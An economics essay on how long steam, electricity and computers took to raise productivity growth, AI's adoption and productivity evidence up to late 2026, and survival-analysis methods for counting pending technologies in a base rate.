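Electricity and computers each took about four decades to get from their first sale to a surge in American productivity growth. Economists usually date steam's main effect on British growth to about 1850, some 80 years after James Watt patented his engine and nearly 140 years after Thomas Newcomen built the first widely used steam engine. Whether these three cases show that the lag has shortened depends on the dates chosen.

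### Why steam took so long

Newcomen's 1712 engine cooled its steam inside the main cylinder, so the fire had to reheat the metal for every stroke. It burned so much coal that people mostly used it in mines. In 1765 Watt realised that the steam could condense in a separate cold vessel while the cylinder stayed hot, and patented the idea in 1769.

*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) measures steam's effect on British growth with the methods economists use for computers. It puts coal use at about 30 pounds per horsepower per hour for Newcomen's engines and 12.5 for Watt's. At those rates, a 50-horsepower engine running 12 hours a day for 300 days would have burned about 2,400 tons of coal a year with Newcomen's design and 1,000 with Watt's. Despite this saving, water power was still cheaper for many users.

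| | 1800 | 1830 | 1870 | 1907 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam horsepower in Britain | 35,000 | 165,000 | 2,060,000 | 9,659,000 |
| Water horsepower in Britain | 120,000 | 165,000 | 230,000 | 178,000 |
| Yearly cost of one steam horsepower in a Lancashire mill | £20.4 | £20.4 | £8.0 | £4.0 (1910) |

Steam power did not catch up with water power until 1830, 61 years after Watt's patent. The cost of steam power in the textile districts had not fallen for a generation.

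Watt's engines ran at low pressure, and the large coal savings came from high pressure. Engineers in Cornwall worked this out early in the nineteenth century because the tin mines there paid a lot for coal. But Cornish engines made up only 5 to 10 percent of British steam power, and Lancashire mill owners had little reason to copy them, since coal was cheap in Lancashire, the mills needed reliable power, and the new engines cost more to install. High pressure also required much better boilers. It became profitable in textile mills only after the invention of the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s, and engineers raised pressures much further after 1850, when physicists could explain why this saved coal. A good engine burned 5 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour by the middle of the century and 2 pounds by the early twentieth century. At those rates, the engine in the example would have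 needed 400 tons a year, and later 160.

Ships depended on high-pressure steam even more, because coal took up space that could have held cargo. In 1870 a steamer could profitably sail about 3,500 miles. By the 1890s British steamers could make money on voyages to California and the Far East.

### What steam added to growth

Crafts estimated how many percentage points a year steam added to the growth of British labour productivity:

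| Period | Engines in mines and factories | Railways | Steamships | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

(A working-paper version, Crafts (2003), left out steamships and put the last two totals at 0.38 and 0.21. Some later writers still quote those figures, which make steam's contribution seem to fade faster than it did.)

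Steam added little to productivity growth at first because it was a small part of the economy. Steam horsepower per worker grew 3.9 percent a year in both 1800–30 and 1870–1910. In the first period, income from steam engines was only 0.4 percent of national income, so this growth added 0.4 percent of 3.9, or about 0.02 percentage points, to annual productivity growth. In the second, the share was 2.2 percent, and the same growth added about 0.09 points.

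The other part of the contribution comes from cheaper power. Between 1870 and 1910, the yearly cost of a horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 after inflation. Across 9.66 million horsepower, the saving was worth about 1.8 percent of the economy's output, or 0.05 percentage points a year over four decades.

Railways contributed to productivity growth much sooner. The first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830, and about 7,000 miles of track were open by the early 1850s. By 1855 the capital invested in railways equalled 30 percent of a year's national output. Railways supplied four fifths of steam's contribution to productivity growth in 1830–50, and their own contribution peaked at 0.26 percentage points a year in the following two decades. The lag was between zero and 40 years if the railway counts as a separate technology, but more than a century if it counts as a use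 of steam.

According to *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020), Britain's output per worker grew 0.31 percent a year in 1800–30 and 0.92 percent in 1830–60. Steam's contribution rose from 0.02 to roughly 0.27 percentage points, which accounts for about two fifths of the acceleration. This share assumes that the money invested in steam would not otherwise have been invested. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued in the 1960s that investors would have put it into something nearly as good, such as canals, so only the efficiency gains should count. On that view, steam accounts for about a sixth of the acceleration.

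Neither figure includes steam's contribution to inventions in other industries. This contribution was probably small before 1850, since inventors had designed all the major textile machines for other kinds of power. It may have been much larger after 1850. The Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, delivered smoother power and made it easier to concentrate production in large factories. Including these effects would raise steam's share but also push its main effect later.

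### Computers did more, sooner

Crafts's answer to the Solow paradox, that economists had expected too much of computers too soon, is easiest to follow when one lines up the technologies by age:

| Technology and start of the count | Period | Age in years | Points added to yearly productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam in Britain (Watt's patent, 1769) | 1800–30 | 31–61 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–50 | 61–81 | 0.20 |
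| | 1850–70 | 81–101 | 0.41 |
| Electricity in the United States (first power sales, 1882) | 1899–1929 | 17–47 | 0.54 |
| Information technology in the United States (first computer sales, 1951) | 1974–90 | 23–39 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–95 | 40–44 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 45–50 | 1.79 |

Steam never added as much to productivity growth as information technology was adding when Solow made his remark. Much of the difference is again due to size. American information technology earned 3.3 percent of income in 1974–90, a share that steam engines, railways and steamships together reached only in the third quarter of the nineteenth century. There was no steam paradox to notice in 1800, because steam supplied only a fifth of Britain's mechanical power.

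Part of the gap arises because American computer prices are adjusted for quality and steam engine prices are not. Crafts estimates that the adjustment adds a little under 0.1 points a year through computer use and about as much through computer manufacture. Subtracting 0.2 points leaves about 0.5 for 1974–90, still more than steam contributed in its best period.

The figure for electricity is much less certain. It comes from Crafts's *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (2002), and nearly half of it is an estimate of what factories gained by reorganising around motors. Later figures from Crafts and Woltjer average only 0.11 points a year over the same three decades, or 0.19 with a smaller allowance for reorganisation. By those estimates, electricity contributed no more to growth than steam did in 1830–50, although it was a younger technology at the time.

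The 2002 paper concluded from these comparisons that the wait for a significant payoff "has fallen over time". Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, seems still to hold this view, calling the lag "substantial" for steam and electricity, the first two of the three cases.

### The same three cases with different dates

Edquist and Henrekson compared the same technologies but reached a different conclusion about the two most recent. They put the lag at 40 to 50 years for both electricity and information technology. For steam, they put it at about 140 years from Newcomen's engine, or 85 to 90 years from Watt's. They measured when productivity growth rose, whereas Crafts measured how much each technology contributed to it. A technology can contribute to growth while overall productivity growth stays slow, as computers did during the slump before 1995. Edquist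 and Henrekson's measure is the relevant one here because transformation depends on growth in the whole economy.

It depends on the dates chosen, though. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the lag to the year when growth sped up (1830 for steam, 1919 for electricity, 1995 for computers). The second is the lag to the middle of the strongest period (1860, 1924 and 2000).

| Start of the count | Steam in Britain | Electricity in the United States | Computers in the United States |
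|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest candidate | 118–148 years (Newcomen's engine, 1712) | 88–93 years (Faraday's discovery, 1831) | 48–53 years (the transistor, 1947) |
| Usual candidate | 61–91 years (Watt's patent, 1769) | 37–42 years (power on sale, 1882) | 44–49 years (computers on sale, 1951) |
| Late candidate | About 20 years (high-pressure boilers, early 1840s) | 25–30 years (Jovanovic and Rousseau's date, 1894) | 14–19 years (personal computers, 1981) |

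In the top row, the lag falls steeply and steadily. In the middle row, it falls from steam to electricity and then stops falling. In the bottom row, steam is no slower than electricity. Edquist and Henrekson similarly note that if the high-pressure engine was the real breakthrough, steam took only 20 to 40 years.

The middle row, which starts the clock at first commercial use, is the best of the three because it avoids most of the problems with the other two. The top row compares unlike things, since Faraday found a scientific principle while Newcomen sold working engines. The bottom row is worse because it depends on knowing in hindsight that high pressure was the version of steam that mattered. An observer in 1780 looking at Watt's engine could not have known to start the clock sixty years later, and a forecaster today has the same difficulty with any new technology. But if the middle row's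 rule is read strictly, steam's clock starts with Newcomen, because mine owners were already paying for his engines, and the lag would be about 120 to 150 years.

The length of the lag also depends on the end date chosen. Edquist and Henrekson end steam's lag at 1850 because its contribution roughly doubled then, but growth in output per worker had already tripled after 1830. The periods are 20 or 30 years long, so nobody can date steam's effect to within a decade.

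### Adoption got faster but transformation did not

The average adoption lag fell from more than a century for steamships to under a decade for the internet. The lag from a technology's arrival to faster productivity growth shows no sign of a similarly large fall between electricity and computers. On the usual dates, it was 37 years for electricity and 44 for computers, but the dates are too uncertain for the seven-year difference to mean anything.

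One plausible reason is that better transport and communication help a technology reach its first users in a country sooner but do little to speed up the later stages of adoption. British mill owners waited mainly for better engines, and American manufacturers waited mainly for cheap power and for their old factories to wear out. Faster news of an invention would hardly have shortened either wait, although faster improvement in engines would have shortened the first.

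This explanation fits the evidence, but two cases are too few to test it. They also don't show that the transformation lag is fixed at about 40 years. Electricity and computers may have had coincidentally similar lags for different reasons.

### How far three cases can go

Three lags are a very small sample. Even if there were no trend, they would come out in descending order one time in six.

All three technologies also succeeded, so their lags don't show how often technologies succeed. As with adoption lags, truncation tends to make these lags appear to shorten even if they haven't, because a technology that went on sale in 1951 and needed 90 years could not join the list until 2041. That makes the lack of a decline between electricity and computers a little more convincing.

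Each figure also comes from a single leading country. In the United States, steam overtook water power only in the 1860s, about thirty years after it drew level in Britain. The lag for computers has an end date only in the United States, because most of Europe missed the productivity surge. In most of Europe, computers had been on sale for fifty years by 2001 and had not yet raised growth.

The weakest part of these lag estimates is the assumption that the technology caused the productivity surge used as the end date. Edquist and Henrekson think a sharp test of this may be infeasible, especially for the older cases, and they offer their comparison as a check on whether the patterns are consistent with it. Steam accounts for between a sixth and two fifths of Britain's acceleration, and electricity for between an eighth and a half of the American surge of the 1920s. If the true shares are near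 the bottom of those ranges, the surges mostly had other causes, and the lags are poor evidence of how long the technologies took to raise productivity.

The cases are not independent either, because later technologies relied on earlier ones. Steam drove many of the first electric generators, and computers needed an electricity network that already reached nearly every office and factory. Watt's customers had no comparable system to draw on. The lag may have been shorter for electricity than for steam partly because of infrastructure left by earlier technologies. If so, a new technology would benefit only to the extent that it could run on what already existed.

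## How far has AI moved from arrival to transformation by the end of 2026?

AI has arrived and more than a billion people use it, but nobody has shown that it has made a whole economy grow faster. This is roughly where it stands on the path that electricity and computers followed:

| Stage | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Arrival | November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT |
| Adoption | About 25% of American businesses with employees |
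| Intensity of use | Light in most firms, heavy in software development |
| Effect on productivity | Clear gains on some tasks, but 89% of executives report none for their firm |
| Transformation | No sign yet: American output per hour grew 2.1% in the latest year, about its average since late 2019 |

### When AI arrived

Companies have sold AI since at least the 1980s, when the leading products were expert systems, programs that followed hand-written rules. The current boom is in generative AI, which produces text, code and images. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) date AI's arrival from the release of ChatGPT, which makes it four years old. Counting from expert systems would make it about forty, the age at which electricity and computers raised American growth.

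The later date better suits generative AI, which does work that the older programs could not. But a future historian could move the date again and decide that the real breakthrough was AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. By late 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Carollo and colleagues cite evidence that these tasks keep getting longer and that better algorithms make models about three times as efficient each year. Most surveys of firms therefore describe the use of models much weaker than those now on sale.

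### How many people and firms use it

OpenAI said in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people, about one in seven people in the world, use its products each week, though that count includes people who ask only one question a week. The economist Nicholas Bloom told the Chinese news outlet Yicai that people use AI more outside work than at work, unlike earlier technologies such as computers (Gao 2026). Private use of a free service adds little to measured output.

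The best figures on firms' use of AI come from the US Census Bureau, which surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the Bureau has changed its question twice. In November 2025 it broadened the question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used in any business function. In October 2026 it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" because an executive order required agencies to use that name.

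| What the Census Bureau asked about | Date | Share of businesses answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| AI in producing goods or services | September 2023 | 3.7% |
| | Late 2025 | About 10% |
| AI in any business function | Mid-November 2025 | 17.3% |
| | Early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| "Super Intelligence" in any business function | Mid-October 2026 | 24.2% |
| | 1 November 2026 | 25.0% |

The first two figures come from Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, and the rest from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The jump from 10 to 17 percent reflects the broader question, but the change of name seems to have made little difference. Businesses have also adopted AI faster than they expected. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 20 and 23 percent of businesses surveyed up to early May expected to be using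 AI within six months. By November, 25 percent were using it.

We cannot yet tell from these figures where adoption will level off. If every business will eventually use AI, the rise from 17.3 to 24.6 percent fits a logistic curve with $b$ of about 0.5, which takes nearly nine years to go from 10 to 90 percent. A curve with a ceiling of 40 percent and $b$ of about 0.84 passes through the same two points, and between them the curves differ by at most about 0.3 percentage points. By October 2028, the first curve would reach 47 percent and the second 36 percent.

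Large firms use AI more than small ones. In the six surveys to early October 2026, an average of 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 21 percent of firms with five to nine. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that the 18 percent of firms using AI around the end of 2025 employed 32 percent of workers. Between 50 and 60 percent of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used it.

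Other surveys give much higher figures. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026 and found that 69 percent of the firms were using AI. They note that recent adoption estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because researchers word the question differently and sample different firms. The Census Bureau counts only use in the previous two weeks, and most of the businesses it covers are small.

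### How much firms use it

The Census counts a business as using AI if it used AI for even one purpose in two weeks. A quarter of businesses using AI in 2026 is therefore a much smaller change than electric motors supplying a quarter of factory power in 1909. Carollo and colleagues conclude that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Of the firms in the Census working paper that had adopted AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of executives by the Atlanta and Richmond Federal Reserve banks, describes adoption as "widespread but shallow".

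More than two thirds of the executives in the four-country survey used AI themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. Suppose, as a rough estimate, that every hour of AI use saves half an hour of work. The average user would then save 0.75 hours a week, or about 2 percent of a 40-hour week. If every worker at the American firms using AI around the end of 2025 saved that much, and those firms employed 32 percent of workers, output per hour across the economy would rise by about 0.6 percent. Spread over the years since ChatGPT's release, that is less than 0.2 percentage points a year, too little to stand out in the national figures.

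Software development is the main exception. Peck (2026) writes in *AI's anti-change agents* that there is little doubt AI has changed how programmers work. But one consultant she interviewed said that companies now write code faster but are no faster at deciding what to build.

### What firms have gained so far

Controlled studies find productivity gains on particular tasks. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth*, cites one in which customer service workers with an AI assistant resolved 14 percent more issues per hour, and another in which consultants using AI completed 12 percent more tasks and worked 25 percent faster. Both studies date from 2023, so newer models may well do better.

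Few firms have seen such gains in their results. In the four-country survey, 89 percent of executives reported no effect of AI on sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90 percent reported none on employment. Peck reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, finds that revenue per worker has been flat at large listed American companies outside the seven biggest technology firms.

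The Atlanta Fed surveyed about 750 executives and found that they thought AI had raised productivity by more than their companies' revenue showed. The researchers attributed the gap to delays before the extra output appears (Bove 2026, *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient*). That may be right, but people can also overestimate how much a tool helps them. Sytsma cites a 2025 experiment in which AI slowed experienced programmers down while they believed it was speeding them up. Today's tools are far better than the ones they used, but the experiment is still a reason not to rely on users' impressions.

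Executives expect more from the next three years. On average they predict that AI will raise productivity by 1.4 percent in total, or about half a percentage point a year. American executives predict 2.25 percent, or about three quarters of a point a year. Those would be respectable gains, but even the American figure is below the 1 to 1.5 points a year that Syverson attributes to past general purpose technologies.

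### Has AI raised American productivity growth?

The best-known argument that AI has moved from arrival toward transformation comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the J-curve. In February, Fortune (2026) reported his estimate that American productivity grew about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the 1.4 percent average of the previous decade. The government had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, but output was still growing at a healthy rate, so each worker must have been producing more. Brynjolfsson concluded that the economy was moving from investing in AI into a "harvest phase".

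The official figures turned out lower:

| Period | Growth in American output per hour |
|---|---|
| 2007–19 | 1.5% a year |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% a year |
| 2024 | 3.0% |
| 2025, Brynjolfsson's estimate | 2.7% |
| 2025, official figure | 2.1% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes these figures. CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs* gives the 2024 figure and an early official estimate of 2.2 percent for 2025. Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* gives the revised 2.1 percent. Brynjolfsson also relied on an early estimate that the economy was growing at an annual rate of 3.7 percent in the last quarter of 2025. The Bureau later put growth in business output in that quarter at 1.5 percent.

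Growth of 2.1 percent is still faster than in the 2010s, but Carollo and colleagues think the pickup mostly reflects causes that came before generative AI spread. The timing supports this view, since the faster average runs from late 2019, three years before ChatGPT. If AI were the main cause, growth should also have risen as more firms used it. Instead, growth was higher in 2024, which began with only about 5 percent of businesses using AI to produce goods or services, than in 2025 or the latest year.

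Revised US data in early 2026 raised estimates of productivity growth but don't show what caused it. The economist Alex Imas wrote in March, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, that the new data were showing signs of AI gains. The revision was large, but the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) explains that statisticians had lowered their count of hours worked from the second quarter of 2024 onwards and left output unchanged.

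The think tank CSIS, in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, offers a different explanation for the rise in productivity. Many firms kept workers they did not need through 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover, and later let their workforces shrink relative to output. That raises output per hour even if nobody adopts a new technology. CSIS therefore compares the present with the recovery after the 2009 financial crisis, when output grew modestly and hours fell. In the boom of 1995–2000, by contrast, output growth rose from its usual 3 percent a year to about 5 percent.

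CSIS tested this explanation by comparing industries. Those that had held on to the most workers through 2021 slowed their growth in hours the most afterwards. None of six measures of an industry's exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, predicted which industries cut back on labour or sped up their productivity growth. This is strong evidence that AI did not cause the acceleration up to 2024, but it is of little use for judging 2025 and 2026, because detailed industry figures end in 2024, when few firms used AI. Hoarded labour is also a one-time source of growth, so it becomes a weaker explanation the longer productivity growth stays above its old rate.

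Data on total factor productivity give little support to the claim that AI has raised efficiency. A San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder rose only 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour rose about 2.5 percent. Sytsma, comparing 2010–19 with the years since 2023, likewise finds that most of the improvement in the growth of output per hour came from capital per hour, whose contribution rose from 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year. This rise doesn't necessarily reflect heavy investment in AI, because capital per hour also rises when hours grow more slowly, and CSIS finds that the growth of capital itself slowed. CSIS puts the slowdown in labour growth at about 1.3 points a year. With capital's share of income at one third, that alone would add about 0.4 points to the contribution of capital per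 hour.

Researchers at the San Francisco Fed see a more hopeful parallel in the late 1990s. According to Bove, they found that output per hour also began to accelerate ahead of total factor productivity around 1996, several years before the full benefits of the internet showed up in the data. Unrecorded spending on reorganisation, the mechanism behind the J-curve, could be holding down measured total factor productivity now as well. But output per hour would also outpace total factor productivity if firms were shedding surplus staff, so we can't tell from the parallel which is happening.

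The latest quarter looks more like the 1990s. The Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output grew at an annual rate of 3.7 percent and hours at 0.1 percent, so productivity grew 3.6 percent. But single quarters are unreliable. Productivity growth was 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.8 percent in the next, and the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics has revised the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4 to 2.1 percent. The increase over the full year, which the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* confirms, is no higher than the average since 2019.

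AI affects output more directly through the building of data centres, which counts as production whether or not the AI later helps anyone. Carollo and colleagues find a sharp rise in this investment, and price increases for memory chips and software large enough to add to overall inflation. A July 2026 Federal Reserve note finds "limited signs of broad-based transformation" in data on output and jobs, even though financial markets have responded strongly to news about AI.

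### Jobs

Most firms report that AI has not changed how many people they employ. In the Census Bureau's survey for November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3 percent of businesses said that AI had raised their employment in the previous six months, 2.0 percent said it had lowered it, and the rest reported no change. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer businesses used AI. Tabarrok notes that at least 92 percent of businesses reported no change in every sector except information.

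The evidence on young workers is more worrying but mixed. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson and his Stanford colleagues Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Their data come from the payroll company ADP and cover 4.6 million workers (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*). The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total employment had not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found in November that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else, such as a weak job market, explains at least part of Canada's decline.

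These studies are better evidence of how intensively firms use AI than of whether it has transformed society. If firms are hiring fewer beginners because of AI, some of them must be using it for substantial work. But a technology can put some people out of work without raising growth, and the reverse is also possible. Slow hiring also has causes unrelated to technology. Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, noted that the American labour force had barely grown over the previous year, so firms had few new workers to hire.

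### Are firms reorganising?

Firms gained most from electric motors and computers when they changed how they worked. Elsie Peng, an economist at Goldman Sachs, estimates that each dollar of computer and communications hardware needed at least $1.70 of complementary investment in software, data systems and reorganisation. Lichtenberg reports Peng's finding that the industries that gained most from computers were those that spent most on redesigning work, rather than the earliest adopters or the biggest buyers of hardware.

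Peng finds that hardware investment for AI is growing faster than it did at the same stage of the computer boom, while spending on reorganisation seems to be growing more slowly than in the 1990s. Official statistics miss some of that spending. An Atlanta Fed survey implies that American firms will spend about $280 billion on AI-related training, software, reorganisation and similar assets in 2026. At Peng's ratio of such spending to hardware investment, that would match about $165 billion of hardware. The comparison is loose because cloud companies now buy most of the hardware and rent it out, whereas in the 1980s firms bought their own computers. A large gap between the two kinds of spending may reflect cloud companies building ahead of demand as much as customers being slow to reorganise.

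Reports from inside companies are consistent with Peng's view. Peck describes a private dinner of personnel executives, one of whom had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what it had bought. Fear of liability is holding back some companies, such as banks worried that a rogue agent could spend a customer's money. In a survey by the AI company Writer and Workplace Intelligence, 29 percent of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI plans, although both firms profit from AI adoption and "sabotage" could cover many kinds of behavior.

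### Is AI a pending case?

It is too early to tell whether AI will meet the lower bar for transformation, because that bar requires about a decade of faster growth and AI arrived only four years ago. American growth has been about 0.7 percentage points above its 2007–19 rate since late 2019. AI can't explain all of that gain, because the period began before AI arrived. Even if it did, the gain would be smaller and shorter than those Syverson lists.

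A transformation may nevertheless have started. The San Francisco Fed researchers note that a long boom is "usually only obvious with the benefit of some hindsight", and if growth stays high into the 2030s, historians may date the acceleration to 2025 or 2026. Bloom points out that steam, electric motors, computers and the internet all had almost no effect on the wider economy in their first five years. AI's record so far is what one would expect whether it eventually raises growth or never does, so it shifts the odds very little.

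AI has also not yet met Karnofsky's stricter bar of a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. National statistics will take much longer to show whether it has, because British growth was also slow in the first decades of that revolution.

Karnofsky's more detailed definition of transformative AI requires only that AI be able to do the work of most full-time jobs. Agents that finish a day's programming are impressive progress towards this, but nobody has shown that they can do a day's work in most occupations. By this definition, transformative AI has not arrived. A tally of technologies in December 2026 should list generative AI as four years old and pending, and should start measuring the lag for transformative AI only when it arrives.

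## How should technologies that have arrived but not transformed be counted in a base rate?

Generative AI is four years old and has not yet transformed society. Solar power, lasers and biotechnology are older and also still pending. Anyone calculating a base rate has to decide how to count such cases. That decision is easiest to examine when every number is known, so the example below uses invented numbers.

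Suppose that experts and investors heralded 20 technologies as revolutionary, with these results so far:

| Outcome | Number | Years since arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Never worked, and the developers gave up | 4 | – |
| Transformed the economy | 6 | Transformation came at 10, 20, 30, 40, 40 and 50 years |
| Pending | 10 | Now 5, 5, 5, 15, 15, 25, 25, 35, 45 and 60 years old |

Three simple rules for the pending cases give three very different base rates:

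| Rule for pending cases | Calculation | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Leave them out | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| Count them as successes | 16 of 20 | 80% |

### What the simple rules assume

Counting the ten pending cases as failures assumes that none of them will ever transform the economy, though three are only 5 years old and the fastest success in the cohort took 10 years. Counting them as successes assumes that all ten will, including one that has already had 60 years. The share that eventually transforms the economy must therefore lie between 30 percent, the result of the first rule, and 80 percent, the result of the second.

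Leaving pending cases out makes the base rate depend on how quickly people recognise failure. A success can be dated to when growth speeds up, but a technology that arrives and then disappoints rarely has a date of failure, because somebody is usually still selling it or working on it. In the invented cohort, the only confirmed failures are the four technologies that never worked. Among the 16 that arrived, all six settled cases are successes, so leaving out the pending ones would give a success rate of 100 percent. Histories that cover only steam, electricity and computers use this rule without stating it.

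All three rules also leave out time. The chance that a technology will transform the economy within 20 years can differ from the chance that it will do so within 50, so a single percentage can't represent both.

### The survival curve

Medical statisticians face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. They know that each of those patients survived at least until the trial ended, but not how much longer they will live. They call these cases censored. A technology that arrived 25 years ago and has not yet transformed society is also a censored case. It gives full information about its first 25 years, when no transformation happened, and none about later years.

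In 1958 Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a way to use exactly that much information. At each age when a transformation occurs, the analyst counts the technologies that had reached that age without transforming, and works out what share of them transformed then. Multiplying together the shares that did not transform gives the survival curve:

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

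Here $S(t)$ is the share of arrived technologies that have not transformed the economy by age $t$, $n_i$ is the number that reached age $t_i$ without having transformed the economy, and $d_i$ is the number that transformed it at that age.

The calculation starts with the 16 technologies that arrived. Three of them are only 5 years old, so 13 have reached age 10 and could have transformed then. One did, which leaves 12. Two more are only 15 years old, so 10 reached age 20. The rest follows in the same way:

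| Age | Reached this age untransformed | Transformed at this age | Share that did not | Survival curve | Transformed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 1 | 12/13 | 0.923 | 8% |
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.923 × 0.900 = 0.831 | 17% |
| 30 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.831 × 0.857 = 0.712 | 29% |
| 40 | 5 | 2 | 3/5 | 0.712 × 0.600 = 0.427 | 57% |
| 50 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.427 × 0.500 = 0.214 | 79% |

These percentages apply to technologies that have already arrived, but a newly heralded technology may never work. In this cohort 80 percent arrived, so a newly heralded technology's chance of transforming society is 14 percent within 20 years of arrival, 46 percent within 40 and 63 percent within 50. The 30 percent from the first rule is about double the correct figure for 20 years and about half the correct figure for 50.

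On this curve, a technology that is still pending at age 25 has a 74 percent chance (1 − 0.214/0.831) of transforming the economy by age 50, only slightly below the 79 percent chance (1 − 0.214) for a new technology. Few technologies transform anything in their early years, so 25 years without results is little reason for pessimism here.

Suppose ten more years pass and nothing changes except that the pending technologies get older. The simple rules still give 30, 60 and 80 percent, but the survival curve's estimates fall because ten technologies have each gone another decade without transforming the economy. The share of arrived technologies expected to transform it by age 50 falls from 79 to 66 percent, and the chance for a newly heralded technology falls from 63 to 53 percent. The best reason to prefer the curve is that it takes these extra years without transformation into account.

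The method is weakest at the longest lags, where few cases remain. Only two technologies in the cohort reached age 50 without having transformed society, and one of them did so that year. If it had not, the last line of the table would have stayed at 57 percent instead of rising to 79. A standard 95 percent interval for the 79 percent figure runs from 42 to 99 percent, so the method avoids false precision but gives a very wide range.

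### Technologies that people give up on

In the invented cohort, all ten pending technologies could still transform society. In practice, some would have little chance of doing so, because firms had stopped making them or something better had replaced them.

Treating such a case as censored is a mistake because the Kaplan–Meier method assumes that censored cases have the same prospects as those still under observation. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* explains this error with kidney patients, who can leave the group at risk through more than one kind of event. Censoring everyone who has a competing event produces an estimate for an imaginary world in which competing events do not happen. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions*, using deaths from COVID-19 and from other causes as its example, notes that this makes the method overestimate how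 often the event of interest occurs.

The remedy is a competing-outcome estimate, which statisticians call the cumulative incidence. For each age, the analyst multiplies the chance that a technology is still in the running by the share of those still running that transform. Suppose that three of the ten "pending" technologies were in fact superseded, at ages 15, 25 and 45. A technology then has a 58 percent chance of reaching age 40 neither transformed nor superseded. Two of the five that got there transformed, which adds 0.58 × 2/5, or 23 percentage points. Summing over all ages gives:

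| By age | Transformed, if the three count as censored | Transformed, if they count as superseded |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17% | 16% |
| 40 | 57% | 49% |
| 50 | 79% | 61% |

These are again shares of all the technologies that arrived. The 39 percent remaining at age 50 consist of about 28 percent that have been overtaken by something else and about 12 percent that are still pending. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* warns against treating the whole remainder as pending in medical studies, where a patient may have escaped the event of interest only because something else happened first.

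The correction for technologies that have arrived but not transformed society is small at 20 years and large at 50, so forecasters who care about the next decade or two lose little by ignoring it. But someone has to decide when a technology is dead, which is often harder than deciding when a patient is.

### Technologies that will never transform anything

Some technologies stay in use permanently without ever transforming the economy, and lasers may be one of them. Nobody has abandoned lasers, so they don't count as a competing outcome, but they may never transform the economy however long we wait.

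Medical statisticians have a model for this too. In some diseases a share of patients is cured and will never relapse, however long doctors watch them. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) traces the standard version of this cure model to papers from 1949 and 1952. Applied to technologies, it is

$$S(t) = p + (1-p)\,S_u(t)$$

Here $p$ is the share of arrived technologies that will never transform the economy, and $S_u(t)$ is the share of the others that have not done so by age $t$. As $t$ grows, $S_u(t)$ falls to zero and the whole curve flattens at $p$.

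Nobody can observe $p$, the share of technologies that eventually transform the economy, until the slowest successes have done so. For example, in one invented world every technology eventually transforms the economy, with about a 1 percent chance of doing so each year. In another, half never will, and the rest have about a 2.3 percent chance each year.

| Age | Transformed, if all eventually do | Transformed, if half never do |
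|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 18% | 18% |
| 30 | 26% | 25% |
| 40 | 33% | 30% |
| 100 | 63% | 45% |
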